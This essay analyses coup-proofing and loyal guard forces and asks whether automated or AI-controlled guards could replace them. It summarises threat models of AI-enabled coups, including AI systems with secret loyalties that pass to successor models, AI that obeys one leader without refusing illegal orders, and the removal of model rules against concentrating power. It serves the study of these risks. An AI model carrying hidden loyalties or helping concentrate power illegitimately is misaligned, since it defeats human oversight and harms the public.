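# Loyal guard forces as protection against coups, and whether machines could replace them

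## How rulers guard against their own armies

A loyal guard force is an armed body that a ruler keeps separate from the regular army and fills with people he trusts to protect him from that army. Names for such forces include palace guard, presidential guard, republican guard and national guard. Their members often come from the ruler's own family, tribe, sect or home region. They tend to have better pay and newer weapons than ordinary soldiers, and they take orders through a channel that bypasses the defence ministry. Political scientists study these forces as one part of a wider practice called coup-proofing.

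Rulers have good reason to worry about their own officers. Powell (2017), in *Leader Survival Strategies and the Onset of Civil Conflict*, used a dataset of political leaders that includes more than 500 cases of rulers losing office outside the rules. Coups caused more of these exits than rebellions, foreign interventions, popular protests, assassinations and all other irregular causes combined, and over five times as many as rebellions, the next most common cause.

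### Coups and coup-proofing

A coup is the rapid, illegal seizure of the state by a small group inside its own apparatus, usually military officers. An assassin, by contrast, may remove a ruler without putting anyone in his place. Luttwak (2016), in *Coup d'État*, a handbook first published in 1968, gives the description that has shaped most later writing, in which plotters infiltrate a small but critical part of the state and use it to take the rest out of the government's hands. They need only a few units in the right places, but other soldiers, officials and the public must then accept the new leaders quickly. Erica De Bruin, a political scientist who studies coups, says in Hamilton College's *De Bruin Book Addresses Hot Topic* that the force behind a coup, or the threat of it, usually has to come from the regular military, which is why rulers watch the army first.

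*Coup-Proofing* (Quinlivan 1999), a RAND Corporation analyst's study of Saudi Arabia, Iraq and Syria, defines coup-proofing as "the set of actions a regime takes to prevent a military coup". If, as Luttwak argued, plotters succeed by turning a small part of the state against the rest, a ruler can try to arrange the state so that controlling any one small part is not enough to stage a coup.

Plotters in Arab states attempted 55 coups between March 1949 and the end of 1980, and about half succeeded. Syria alone had fifteen successful coups from 1949 to 1970, three of them in 1949. Hafez al-Asad took power there in a bloodless coup in November 1970, and no later coup against him succeeded. Successful coups also stopped in Iraq after Saddam Hussein became president in 1979. Both men were still in power when Quinlivan wrote, despite military defeats and, in Saddam's case, wide predictions that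 his officers would remove him after he lost the 1991 Gulf War. Both regimes later fell, though not to coups. A US-led invasion removed Saddam in 2003, and a rebel offensive drove out Asad's son and successor, Bashar, in December 2024.

The survival of Quinlivan's three regimes doesn't prove that their precautions saved them. In *6+1 Questions*, an interview about her book on coup prevention, De Bruin (2021) makes the same criticism of many earlier studies, which looked at rulers who took precautions and stayed in office. Something else might explain why those rulers survived. Quinlivan mentions some other possible explanations. By 1980, Arab officers had lost prestige through defeat in war, military governments had failed to solve their countries' problems, and civilian technocrats had gained influence. Comparisons across many countries are a better test of whether coup-proofing works, while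 Quinlivan's article is valuable for its account of how rulers do it.

### Quinlivan's five elements

Quinlivan found that rulers in all three countries used the same five arrangements. They relied on family, ethnic and religious loyalties, kept an armed force parallel to the army, had several security agencies watch the army and one another, fostered technical skill in the regular army, and provided the money to pay for these measures.

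The loyalties come first because the other measures depend on them. Each regime rested on what Quinlivan calls a "community of trust", a group whose members are willing to act together. The ruler puts its members in the posts from which someone could launch or stop a coup, and applies looser standards elsewhere, since the group is usually too small to staff the whole state. In Iraq the trusted men came from Saddam's home town, Tikrit. The Baath Party, the Arab nationalist party that took power there in 1968, kept files on each member's tribal ties, and Saddam used them to move associates into key positions and men he doubted into marginal ones. The leadership found its dependence on Tikritis embarrassing enough that in 1976 it banned public figures from using names that revealed their tribe or locality. Saddam later became quite open about this dependence, and married two of his daughters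 to important officials.

Ethnic stacking is the practice of filling key units and commands with members of the ruler's own ethnic, tribal or religious group. *The Ethnic Stacking in Africa Dataset* (Harkness 2022) records the practice across African countries from independence to 2018. Syria is a clear Middle Eastern case. By 1970, officers from the Alawites, a religious minority of about 12 percent of the population, held nearly all the principal positions of power. Group loyalty only partly explains the practice. In *The Guardianship Dilemma*, McMahon and Slantchev (2015) emphasize self-interest instead, arguing that rulers appoint people who profit most from the present order and therefore have the least to gain by overthrowing it.

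A parallel force is an armed force that answers to the ruler outside the regular army's chain of command. A presidential guard is a parallel force stationed near the ruler to protect him and the seat of government. According to Quinlivan, a parallel force must be large enough, loyal enough and close enough to fight any disloyal unit near the few places that matter in a coup, but it does not have to match the army in size or beat it in a civil war. It also needs the same sort of equipment as the army, or regular officers will not take it into account. Plotters depend on speed, so a guard can do them great damage just by delaying them.

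The Saudi National Guard shows why a guard force's location matters. It recruits from the tribes that stood by Ibn Saud, the kingdom's founder, when some of his own warriors revolted in 1929. In the 1970s Saudi planners sent the regular army to new military cities on the country's periphery and garrisoned Guard units at Jeddah, Riyadh and Ha'il, between the army and the capital. This is an example of counterbalancing, which means dividing armed power among rival forces so that none can seize the state unopposed. But De Bruin warns that the regular army may resent its rivals enough to attempt a coup.

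Rulers also need someone to find out what their officers are planning, and that person becomes a threat too. In June 1973 Nazim Kzar, the security chief of Iraq's Baath Party, almost carried out a successful coup, although it was poorly organised and lacked political support. Quinlivan attributes his near success to his being the regime's only security chief. Iraqi leaders afterwards created more security agencies, gave them overlapping duties and kept reorganising them. Agencies competing to inform the ruler have a motive to report on one another, provided each has direct access to him. In Syria, perhaps three or four security chiefs had the right to telephone Asad.

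Fear also keeps such services loyal. Iraqi security men had taken part in the regime's abuses and could not expect mercy from its successors. Quinlivan cites a journalist's report that 300 secret policemen and guards defended a prison against Kurdish rebels and that none of the defenders survived.

Quinlivan argues that skilled officers can make a ruler safer from a coup because they understand its risks. If they may have to fight a parallel force, they conclude that they need several times its strength, so they must bring more units into the plot. That means more conspirators and more messages between them, which makes an informer more likely to hear of it. Trained planners also like detailed plans, which take time to prepare and leave evidence to discover. All three regimes accordingly built systems of military education from the cadet academy to the staff college, while breaking down the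 officers' sense of themselves as one body with common interests.

Technical skill is the least secure of the five elements, and Iraq does not clearly support including it. According to Powell, Saddam severely limited his army's training and relaxed that policy only in the mid-1980s, when Iranian troops had come within about 100 kilometres of Baghdad. Both accounts may be partly true, since a ruler can run good schools and still forbid the large exercises in which units learn to work together.

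Rulers spend money on duplicate armies and agencies, and they also use it to buy allegiance more widely. The Saudi government passes subsidies to the tribes through the National Guard, which lets families stay on their traditional land while their men serve in its units. Oil revenue makes this easy, because a state funded by oil hardly needs to tax its subjects. Syria never had that kind of income. Its rulers handed out import licences and let security officials profit from smuggling across the Lebanese border, which gave those officials another reason to hold on to their posts and to keep the ruler who could dismiss them in power.

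### Why a loyal guard does not settle the matter

All these precautions respond to a problem that political scientists call the guardianship dilemma. A force strong enough to protect a ruler is also strong enough to remove him. As McMahon and Slantchev describe it, the ruler can either build the force and risk a coup or do without it and stay exposed to rebels and foreign enemies. They use a formal model to argue that rulers face this dilemma less often than people suppose, because soldiers who seize the state must then face its enemies themselves.

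A parallel force can itself threaten the ruler it protects. Saddam's Republican Guard began as a small formation in the capital, and he replaced its members with Baathists and, increasingly, men from Tikrit. During the war with Iran he needed good troops at the front and expanded the Guard far beyond what his inner circle could supply, so it took in recruits from many communities and drafted college students. Each expansion made the Guard less trusted, and after 1991 he created a smaller force within it, the Special Republican Guard, whose tasks included protecting the core of the regime from the ordinary Republican Guard.

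Soldiers can also bring down a ruler by failing to defend him. Paine (2022), in *Reframing the Guardianship Dilemma*, argues that dictators fear a competent army mainly because it has little motive to save them, and less because it might stage a coup. Capable armies often survive a change of regime intact, so their officers have less to lose by letting a popular uprising succeed.

That argument bears on a second difficulty, the loyalty-competence trade-off. Rulers who choose commanders for loyalty tend to get less military skill, and those who choose for skill tend to get less loyalty. Powell describes how, in Iraq after Saddam, Prime Minister Nuri al-Maliki replaced dozens of experienced intelligence officers in 2010 with inexperienced men loyal to his party, and how as many as two army divisions reportedly fled from some 800 Islamic State fighters in 2014. The collapse had other causes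 too, including shortages of men, equipment and training.

McMahon and Slantchev doubt that a sensible ruler would trade skill for loyalty. Skill costs him nothing extra, but troops and weapons cost money, so he should prefer a capable general with fewer resources to a loyal but incompetent one who wastes them. The advice seems sound, but it assumes that a ruler can limit a general's resources precisely enough to keep him both useful and harmless.

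Quinlivan found that the parallel units were often better trained and better armed than the regular army, so loyalty had not made them incompetent. Instead, the forces as a whole were used less effectively. Before the 1973 Arab-Israeli war, both Egypt and Syria received several hundred new Soviet tanks. Egypt gave them to the brigades that led its attack, while Syria gave them to reserve divisions and its Republican Guard, and sent its first wave forward in older tanks. According to the Iraqi army's chief of staff at the time, Iraq's Republican Guard invaded Kuwait in 1990 without his knowledge.

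### Bodyguard, parallel force, army and police

A ruler relies on three layers of people to stay in office and needs something different from each. One is the bodyguard, which physically protects him and his closest associates. It has to be with him at all times, because a harsh regime gives many people a personal reason to kill its leader. It can stop an assassin but not an armoured column.

The parallel force's job is to stop an army column that moves against the ruler. Its soldiers may never have to fire if the army's officers believe they would, so outsiders as well as the ruler must believe the soldiers are loyal.

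The wider army and the police make up the outermost and by far the largest layer. According to Quinlivan, a ruler can survive a passive army, since only its active opposition threatens him, but not passive police and security services, because they have to go out and work every day. Only police officers in daily contact with the public can notice unrest turning into insurrection and contain it in time.

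Iraq's layers of security forces were tested after its defeat in 1991, when some regular units in the south rose against the regime and much of the population joined them, while the Kurds revolted in the north. Baghdad, a city of about four million, stayed quiet. Republican Guard brigades were stationed there, and the regular police and security units remained at their posts. Quinlivan credits these forces, but he also points to the many residents who owed their livelihoods to the government, the comparatively little harm that coalition bombing had done to the city's population, and the authorities' continued control of the food supply.

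A ruler's loyal core consists of the people whose active loyalty the regime needs in a crisis. It includes the bodyguard and the dependable part of the parallel force. It is harder to say how much of the police and administration belongs to it, and the answer directly affects what technology could change. Brooks, in *Understanding Current Threats to Democracy*, argues that scholars who worry about democracy have focused too narrowly on the armed forces because they presume that whoever holds the tools of large-scale violence is the main danger. He argues that they have paid too little attention to newer means of coercion.

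A hypothetical automated guard, in which armed machines did the work of a presidential guard or parallel force, would be an extreme case of such means. A ruler who had one would not need to recruit thousands of relatives and fellow tribesmen to fill its ranks. People would still have to build, supply and command it, however, and police would still have to patrol the streets unless machines did that too. It is therefore an open question whether he would need fewer loyal people overall, and if so, how few.

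## The case that machines could replace the loyal guard

People who think machines could replace a loyal guard start from David Hume's claim about why rulers needed one. In his 1741 essay *Of the First Principles of Government*, the Scottish philosopher argued that the governed are always the stronger side, so rulers have nothing to support them except opinion. He thought this was also true of military despotisms. A sultan of Egypt or a Roman emperor might drive his harmless subjects like animals, but he had to lead his guards, the Mamluk slave soldiers or the Praetorian Guard, "like men, by their opinion".

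### Why armed men had to be willing

Hume used "opinion" to mean what people believe about their government. They may hold what he called opinion of interest, the belief that the government benefits them and is about as good as any other they could easily set up. They may also believe that the ruler has a right to govern, or that property owners have a right to what they own. Hume thought a government was very secure when opinion of interest prevailed among the people who held the weapons.

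Hume thought reward and fear mattered less. A ruler can strengthen his hold on particular people by rewarding them, but they will look to him for rewards only if they already expect him to be in charge. Fear is also limited, because one man can do little by his own strength, so a tyrant is frightening only if others will act for him. Whether they will depends on their own opinions and on what each of them supposes the rest think.

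A machine guard would undermine the point about reach, because it would let one man hurt people far away without first winning over anyone to carry the weapons. His subjects would still have to believe that the machines worked, but he could convince them of that much more easily than of his right to govern.

In *On Violence* (1970), the political theorist Hannah Arendt considered the possibility that machines could replace loyal forces. She separated power, which people have when they act together, from violence, which depends on weapons and other implements. She argued that governments have always been so much better armed than their citizens that improvements in weapons hardly affect a revolution's chances, but that this advantage lasts only while soldiers and police obey. In the Hungarian revolution of 1956, weapons changed hands within a few hours. After student protests shook the French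 state in 1968, President Charles de Gaulle went to see his generals in Germany. Arendt took the trip as evidence that he could not simply order the army to help him and had to win its support with concessions.

Hannah Arendt argued that no government had ever rested on violence alone. Even a totalitarian ruler who relies mainly on torture needs secret police and informers. Slave owners were always outnumbered by their slaves and depended on solidarity among themselves. The one future exception she allowed was robot soldiers, which would remove the human factor and might "permit one man with a push button to destroy whomever he pleased".

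Arendt had read a forecast by the engineer M. W. Thring that robots would make human soldiers completely obsolete "within a very few years". More than half a century later, armies still rely on human soldiers, so the forecast was badly wrong about timing. Arendt's own claim was conditional, so the delay does not refute it.

Her exception covers only killing, though, not governing. She held that violence can destroy power but can never create it. She thought Stalin's officials abandoned his methods after his death because they realised that more terror would paralyse the country, even though terror was the best protection against an insurrection. On this account, a ruler with robot soldiers might be safe from revolt but unable to keep his country functioning. To do without supporters altogether, he would also need machines to do the ordinary work of people who cooperate with a government.

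In the Hannah Arendt Center's *The Impact of Modern Warfare on Power and Politics* (2013), Roger Berkowitz thought that drones were already turning into the robot soldiers Arendt had described. He conceded that no tyrant is fully independent, because people must build, program and maintain the machines. But he argued that programmers and electricians in a violent state can justify their jobs far more easily than soldiers and secret agents who arrest and kill dissenters. If he is right, a ruler could fill many essential posts with people who merely tolerate him, whereas a human guard needs people who will shoot for him. This does not make the technicians loyal, since someone who can easily justify maintaining drones for one ruler can probably justify maintaining them for the next.

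### Repression without a payroll

Arendt explained why rulers need enforcers, and Heather Roff, a researcher on autonomous weapons, asked what it costs to keep them and what would happen if that cost disappeared. Most of the debate about weapons that select and attack targets without a human ordering each attack dealt with war between states. Roff's 2016 post on the political science blog Duck of Minerva considered how dictators might use them at home.

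Roff relied on a theory of political survival that Bruce Bueno de Mesquita and several co-authors had developed since the 1990s. In this theory, the selectorate is everyone with some say in choosing the leader, and the winning coalition is the supporters he must keep to stay in office. The coalition may include millions of voters in a democracy and perhaps a few dozen officers and officials in a military dictatorship. A leader can provide public goods, such as roads and safe streets, which benefit everyone, or private goods, such as money and posts, which he can reserve for his supporters. Satisfying a few dozen people with private goods costs far less than satisfying millions, so leaders with small coalitions tend to rely on them.

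Coalition members also stay because they might lose their place under a new ruler. Suppose a ruler has 100 units of revenue and needs ten supporters out of a selectorate of 1,000. A challenger could offer each of the ten up to 10 units to change sides, but he could not credibly promise to keep them afterwards. If he later picked ten supporters at random, each defector would have a one in a hundred chance of a place. The ruler can therefore keep his supporters loyal with steady payments of less than 10 units each. If a ruler needed 500 supporters, a defector's chance would be one in two, and fear of exclusion would be much weaker.

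Roff asked what would happen if a leader could cheaply and reliably oppress the coalition that keeps him in office, which would give him less reason to reward its members. She suggested that weapons connected to systems that track people's movements, faces and online activity could replace the large police force or militia that repression has always required. The leader would not have to pay the machines rents, the extra income that people get from political favour, or worry that they would ask for more or stop supporting a policy. He could also use them to intimidate the coalition.

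She expected such weapons to spread from the armies that developed them to governments that could not build their own, through open sales or the black market. A dictator would then need only the money to buy them. Her post does not discuss what else a supplier might ask in return.

Roff raised the objection that automated repression is science fiction because leaders need large bureaucracies, whose staff want something in exchange for their support. She accepted that this had been true of every regime to date, but replied that nobody had yet seen a system of oppression that did not depend on human beings. Earlier regimes always had to satisfy some of their enforcers, who were corruptible, insincere, jealous and fickle. History therefore cannot rule out automated repression, but her answer does not show that a government could collect taxes or run ports without willing officials, which was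 half of the objection.

She also considered the argument that constant surveillance and terror rarely work for long because people eventually rise up. She replied that whether they do depends on the type of regime, its technology and its access to foreign aid or other revenue that does not come from its people. She added that even a few regimes that succeeded in ruling this way would set a precedent that attracted other rulers.

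A commenter on the post suggested a version that would work with much less advanced technology. Even if riot-control robots still required many human operators, there would be fewer operators than riot police, and they would work in a few buildings where digital records would show what each of them did. A small number of armed loyalists could then supervise many unarmed operators, so the ruler would still need loyal people, but far fewer of them.

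The coalition theory suggests that this arrangement has a drawback, because each supporter becomes more valuable to a rival as their number falls. If the ruler in the example above needed only two supporters instead of ten, a challenger could offer each of them up to 50 units. The problem goes away only when nobody is left whose support a rival could usefully buy.

### AI that is loyal to one person

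Roff had left open who would run the rest of the state. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar took up that question in *AI-Enabled Coups*, published in April 2025 by the research organisation Forethought. They considered AI systems that surpass the best human experts in the fields that matter most for taking power, such as weapons development and strategic planning, and that control robots capable of replacing soldiers and manual workers. With those assumptions, machines could supply the cooperation that Arendt thought violence could never produce. Davidson and his co-authors argued that such AI would create three new risk factors for coups.

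AI workers could be loyal only to an institution's leader. Human staff have to be persuaded or paid, and some of them will resign, leak or refuse. A leader who replaced them with AI systems built to follow his instructions would remove those checks on his conduct. One report gives the example of a government that buys robot soldiers during a crisis with a rival state. The designers train the robots to obey both the law and the head of state but give no clear guidance on what to do when the two conflict, so in some circumstances the robots carry out illegal orders. No one has to be planning a coup when the robots are built, because the head of state is usually the lawful commander of the armed forces and can ask for obedient weapons on those grounds.

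A secret loyalty is an AI system's hidden disposition to serve a particular person or group. The head of an AI company might direct obedient systems to build a successor that secretly served him, and that successor could pass the loyalty on to later models. An army might eventually buy weapons with the same loyalty built in. Davidson and his co-authors thought that in 2025 it would have been very difficult to give a prominent system a secret loyalty without anyone noticing. They expected it to become easier as AI systems took over more of the work of developing AI.

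The remaining risk factor is exclusive access. A few executives or officials might have access to AI that was much better than anyone else's at designing weapons, planning strategy, persuading people or breaking into computer systems. They could use it to gain power even if the army had not automated anything.

AI that obeys institutional leaders is the most promising development for a ruler in office who wants a dependable guard. Exclusive access to AI, or AI with secret loyalties, is at least as likely to help his rivals.

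The report describes how military automation could lead to a coup. Armies are cautious about autonomous weapons, but they deploy them anyway because they fear falling behind rival states. Once machines can fully replace soldiers in some units, whoever commands those units no longer has to persuade soldiers to join a coup. Davidson and his co-authors regard that need for persuasion as the main reason mature democracies rarely have military coups, because soldiers there are loyal to democratic institutions and expect other soldiers to be loyal too.

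A coup might not require a fully automated army, they add, because coups have succeeded with a few battalions that could stop others from intervening. Quinlivan makes a similar point that a parallel force need not match the whole army. But Luttwak's plotters also needed the rest of the army and the public to accept the new leaders quickly. A few automated battalions could replace the plotters' own troops, but they would not necessarily bring about that acceptance.

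The report also describes three other military routes to power: secret loyalties in the army's weapons, hacking, and quickly building a new force in secret. As an example of the last, a head of state might misuse government procurement to build a personal guard. According to the report, all three risk factors depend on AI far more advanced than the systems of 2025. AI loyalties, open or secret, would matter only once governments and armies had widely adopted such systems.

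### Soldiers as a restraint on government

Davidson and his co-authors worry about a person who wants power. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) describe how the restraints on a government might weaken even if nobody intended it. They argue that states serve human interests partly because states depend on people to work, pay taxes and fight. They add that even totalitarian states need people to staff their police, intelligence services and military.

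On this account, human security forces restrain a government in two ways. A government cannot antagonise them too much, or do too much harm to the part of the population they come from, because they might overthrow it or let others do so. They can also use their own judgement and refuse particular orders, either as a whole organisation or as individual officers.

Automation gives a government less reason to avoid antagonising its security forces, because machines have no relatives in the crowd and no grievances about their treatment. The government could harm any part of the population without harming its enforcers' families. Paine's worry about armies that will not bother to save a dictator would no longer apply either. A machine has no career under the next government to protect, so a ruler would not have to give it a stake in his survival.

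Automation more directly weakens the restraint that comes from people's ability to refuse orders. A general who wants to fire on a crowd needs every layer of command beneath him to pass on the order and somebody to carry it out. Each of those people can delay, pretend to misunderstand or say no. If machines replaced them, only the few people giving the order could be needed to agree. Kulveit and colleagues add that AI would strengthen surveillance, so a government might predict and suppress unrest before it tested the loyalty of the remaining human forces.

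Kulveit and colleagues give several reasons why states would automate, including competition with other states and lower administrative costs. AI officials would also appeal to a government that wanted more control, since they would not take bribes, build up their own followings or challenge a superior out of conviction. But Kulveit and colleagues say this depends on the systems being "successfully controlled". Much of their paper is about how humans, including politicians, could gradually lose influence over institutions run by AI. A ruler who automated his state to get rid of unreliable subordinates might end up as a figurehead.

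Oil states offer a partial precedent. Kulveit and colleagues point out that governments with large revenues from outside the domestic economy depend less on their citizens and can use the money to keep the elite and the army loyal. AI could have a similar effect if most tax revenue came from companies that employed few people. Saudi Arabia's rulers still needed men to serve in the National Guard, but automation could remove that need too.

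The argument reappeared in January 2026 in "The Adolescence of Technology", an essay by Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic (Fortune 2026). In a passage quoted by Magee on The Health Care Blog, Amodei writes that "the need to have humans carry out their orders" limits how repressive present autocracies can be. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI*, he names four tools that could help autocracies oppress their citizens, which are swarms of fully autonomous weapons, mass surveillance, personalised propaganda and strategic advice from AI. His main concern about autonomous weapons, The Decoder reports, is that there would be too few "fingers on the button". Critics accuse Anthropic of stoking fear to limit competition, but this argument is much older than the company.

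*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that commanders in an arms race will conclude that AI systems should replace human operators because the systems are faster and possibly cheaper. An army could therefore lose its ability to refuse orders even if no ruler intended it. The paper suggests that rival countries might each benefit from insisting that the other keep humans in control, since humans have some compassion. It leaves open whether an AI system in charge of dangerous weapons could ever allow for the kind of disobedience people are capable of.

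### The argument step by step

These writers do not all make the same case, but it is possible to combine their claims into one argument:

1. A ruler can use force against his subjects only through people who carry out his orders. This is a claim about every government so far.
2. Those people act for reasons of their own, such as pay, kinship, belief or fear of what would follow his fall, and they may stop. This is also a claim about the past.
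3. Machines could do these people's work. In the modest version they would only defend the seat of government against a coup, and in the ambitious version they would also police the streets and run the administration. This is a claim about future systems.
4. The machines would need no reason to obey, and would not refuse orders, change sides or stand aside. This is true of simple machines now. For machines that can replace a soldier, which have to interpret their orders, it is a claim about the future.
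5. The machines would take orders from the ruler, and nobody else could redirect or disable them. This is a claim about future systems.
6. The people who still had to build, supply, repair and command the machines would be fewer than the guards they replaced, or less able or willing to turn on the ruler. This is a claim about future systems.

If all six claims are true, a ruler could stay in office with a much smaller loyal core than any past regime has had. He could do without one entirely only if machines also built, supplied and repaired the automated guard. There is a good deal of historical evidence on the claims about human guards, but none that directly tests the claims about machines, because no ruler has ever had an automated guard.

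A loyal human guard carries out the ruler's orders and resists a rival who tries to give him new ones. A machine that always obeys whoever has the right codes would carry out the ruler's orders, but it would also carry out a rival's if the rival got the codes. According to *Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025), "machine loyalty" is no loyalty at all in human terms, and AI will make authoritarian states less secure. People who believe in the automated guard can answer that a ruler needs only obedience from his weapons, not affection, but this works only if he can keep everyone else from giving them orders.

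Developers might also deliberately build machines that refuse some orders. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* quotes Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, which directs them to refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters. A ruler who wanted a dependable guard would have to remove such rules or find a supplier without them.

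### What machines would add to coup-proofing

The guardianship dilemma exists because human guards have ambitions of their own. If an automated guard obeyed only the ruler, he could make it as strong as he liked without fearing it. He would not need rival guards to watch one another, as Saddam did, but he would have to watch the people who could command, update or disable the machines. There might be few of them, but even one could be as dangerous as Nazim Kzar was in Iraq in 1973.

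A ruler also would not need to fill an automated guard with relatives. Each new recruit to a human guard is another person whose loyalty he has to judge, as Saddam found when he expanded the Republican Guard. An automated guard could grow by copying a system that had already proved obedient, and the ruler could store a copy of that system and return to it if later versions behaved differently. He would then have no military reason to favour one tribe or sect in his guard, though he might still want its political support. But if the original contained a fault or a secret loyalty, every copy would contain it too.

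Machines are expensive, but a ruler would not have to compete with a challenger for their allegiance. Human guards can demand more money in a crisis, when the ruler needs them most, and he must pay them in quiet years too. A manufacturer could also try to demand more by withholding spare parts or updates, so a ruler who controlled his own supply would save the most.

With an automated guard, a ruler would also not have to choose between skill and loyalty, because better aim or navigation does not by itself make a machine more likely to turn against him. He could train the force in large exercises without giving officers from different units a chance to meet and plot. Loyalty is less certain with advanced AI, because a system good enough at strategy to run a campaign might also be harder to control.

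Officers planning a coup would have no reason to wonder whether a machine would refuse to shoot at soldiers, but they might doubt that it would work, especially if it had never been in combat. A human guard can bluff by looking confident, but a ruler with untried machines might have to demonstrate them, and the army's engineers would learn something about their weaknesses by watching.

The number of loyal people a ruler could do without would also depend on which forces he automated. If he automated only his parallel force, he could dispense with thousands of hand-picked soldiers, but he would still need police officers who turned up for work.

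## The case that the danger moves to whoever controls the machines

Even a guard made up entirely of machines would be under the control of the people able to command, update, supply or disable it. The main objection to an automated guard is that these people would have the old guards' power to remove the ruler, and that far fewer of them would be there to restrain one another.

Economists and political scientists have built formal models of the relationship between a ruler and his soldiers. The models are about human soldiers, but they specify what keeps a commander loyal, so we can ask which of those conditions automation would change.

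### Formal models of the guardianship dilemma

Besley and Robinson's *Quis custodiet ipsos custodes* ("who will guard the guards themselves", 2010) models a government that needs an effective army but knows that a strong one might seize power. The government decides how large the army will be and how much to pay it, and the army decides whether to stage a coup. If the government can promise high enough wages, it can have a loyal army of the size it needs. As McMahon and Slantchev summarise the model, a government in a society bitterly divided over public spending cannot credibly promise those wages, so it keeps the army small and accepts a weaker defence. They object that the model cannot explain why coups happen, since the government in it always avoids them.

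A ruler with an automated guard could pay a few controllers very well for much less than an army costs. But he would still have to convince them that he would keep paying, and a controller might suspect that the ruler planned to dismiss him once the machines could run without him.

McMahon and Slantchev's model has two players, a ruler and a general. The ruler picks the general from one of several social groups, some of which gain more than others from the present order. He also chooses how competent the general is and how many troops and weapons to give him. The general then either stays loyal or attempts a coup. Afterwards, he has to defeat an outside threat, such as an invasion or a rebellion, either for the ruler or for himself, and he gets nothing if he loses.

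Let S be the general's strength, which is his competence multiplied by his resources, and let the ruler's own defences have a strength of 1. A coup succeeds with probability S/(S + 1), and the general defeats an outside threat of size T with probability S/(S + T). Ruling the country is worth 1 to him, his place in the present order is worth b, and a coup costs him c whether or not it succeeds. Loyalty brings him b × S/(S + T) on average, and a coup brings him [S/(S + 1)] × [S/(S + T)] − c. Loyalty is at least as good for him when

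T ≥ (S/c) × [S/(S + 1) − (b + c)].

A general four times as strong as the ruler's defences would succeed in a coup 80 percent of the time. With b = 0.25 and c = 0.3, the values McMahon and Slantchev use in their graphs, he would stay loyal against a threat of 4, because loyalty would bring him 0.125 and a coup only 0.1. Against a threat of 1, he would rebel, because loyalty would bring him 0.2 and a coup 0.34. A grave threat keeps him loyal because he would have to face it himself after taking power.

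A ruler who knows the size of the threat can therefore always prevent a coup, if necessary by giving the general too little to fight the threat properly. Coups happen in this model only when the general knows more about the threat than the ruler. If the ruler expects a large threat, he arms the general heavily, and the general turns on him if the threat proves small. If he expects a small one, he is safe from a coup, but his army will be too weak if he is wrong. McMahon and Slantchev cite studies that found coups less likely during wars and international crises. That fits their model, but there are simpler explanations, such as an army at war having fewer opportunities to plot.

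Paine's model adds a third option for the army, which can defend the dictator, overthrow him, or let an uprising or rebellion do so. The dictator decides how far to favour military competence over precautions against a coup. Unlike the general in McMahon and Slantchev's model, Paine's officers do not necessarily lose everything if the outside threat wins, so a competent army is loyal only when a radical movement endangers the whole elite. Dictators therefore put competence first only in a narrow range of circumstances.

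The controllers of an automated guard would probably be more like Paine's officers than like McMahon and Slantchev's general. An engineer who could run the machines would be useful to almost any new government, unless he had done things for the old government that its enemies would not forgive.

### The price of loyalty: a worked example

A much simpler calculation shows how these considerations affect what a ruler has to pay. It is only an illustration, and its numbers do not describe any real regime. Suppose that a guard commander could attempt a coup with a probability p of success. Success would bring him a prize worth V, and failure a penalty worth F, such as prison or death. On average the coup is worth pV − (1 − p)F to him, so he stays loyal if his pay, w, is at least that much:

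w ≥ pV − (1 − p)F

Suppose V is 100 and F is 50. If p is 0.3, the coup is worth 30 − 35, or −5, and the ruler need not pay the commander to stay loyal. If p is 0.5, the ruler must pay him 50 − 25, or 25. If p is 0.9, the ruler must pay him 90 − 5, or 85. The table adds two variations, one with a harsher penalty and one in which five commanders have to act together and split the prize equally.

| Chance of success | One commander, penalty 50 | One commander, penalty 100 | Each of five commanders, penalty 50 |
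|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 25 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 85 | 80 | 13 |

Rival forces help the ruler by lowering p, the chance that a coup succeeds. If a second unit near the palace cut p from 0.9 to 0.5, the ruler could buy a commander's loyalty for 25 instead of 85. Harsher punishment helps much less when a coup is likely to succeed. Doubling the penalty removes the need for pay at p = 0.5, but at p = 0.9 it saves the ruler only 5. Five commanders who had to act together would want 65 in total at p = 0.9, less than the 85 one commander would want alone, because each would risk the full penalty for a fifth of the prize.

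The example leaves out kinship and what Hume called opinion. A commander who believed the ruler had a right to govern, or who could not bring himself to betray a cousin, would stay loyal for less.

### Which terms automation changes

Automation would remove most of the people to whom this calculation applies, since the prize and the penalty would not influence machines. It would also make the regular army less dangerous by adding to the ruler's own defences, which McMahon and Slantchev set at 1. If an automated guard raised them to 10, a coup by the general in the earlier example would succeed 29 percent of the time instead of 80 percent, and he would stay loyal whatever the outside threat. But McMahon and Slantchev take the ruler's defences as given, so their model does not include a commander of those defences who might betray him.

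One person who controlled a whole automated guard would have a much higher p than the commander of a single human unit. He would not have to persuade any soldiers to join him, and there might be no other force near the palace able to stop him. The prize might also be larger because he could keep all of it, while a commander who takes power with human guards owes something to the men who helped him and then has to worry about their loyalty. The machines would protect him as they had protected the last ruler. He would still need officials, police and the public to accept him, as Luttwak's plotters did.

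The ruler could not rely on an outside threat to keep such a person loyal. Suppose the controller were 19 times as strong as the ruler's remaining defences, giving his coup a 95 percent chance of success. With the same b and c as before, McMahon and Slantchev's condition requires an outside threat about 25 times as strong as those defences to deter him, which is stronger than the controller's own force.

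McMahon and Slantchev argue that rulers keep able commanders but limit their resources. To test this, they traced the careers of the 27 men besides Saddam who held posts in the Iraqi high command in 1987 or 1988. Over the next two years or so, 19 of them kept their posts or were promoted, though McMahon and Slantchev call this evidence only suggestive. A ruler with an automated guard would need able engineers in any case, so he could restrain whoever controlled the machines mainly by having fewer or weaker ones. He could then no longer make his guard as strong as he liked.

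A person who controls guard machines might risk less punishment for standing aside during a coup than a guard commander would. A commander who keeps his men in barracks has visibly chosen to do so, but an engineer whose machines fail to start can blame a fault. The ruler might never be sure enough to punish him, and that one failure might be all a plotter needs from him.

But a ruler could watch a few controllers more closely than thousands of guards, knowing each one personally and recording every command they gave. That would lower p, since a plot has to escape discovery before it can begin. Controllers are more dangerous than human guards only if this closer watch doesn't make up for how much more each controller could seize.

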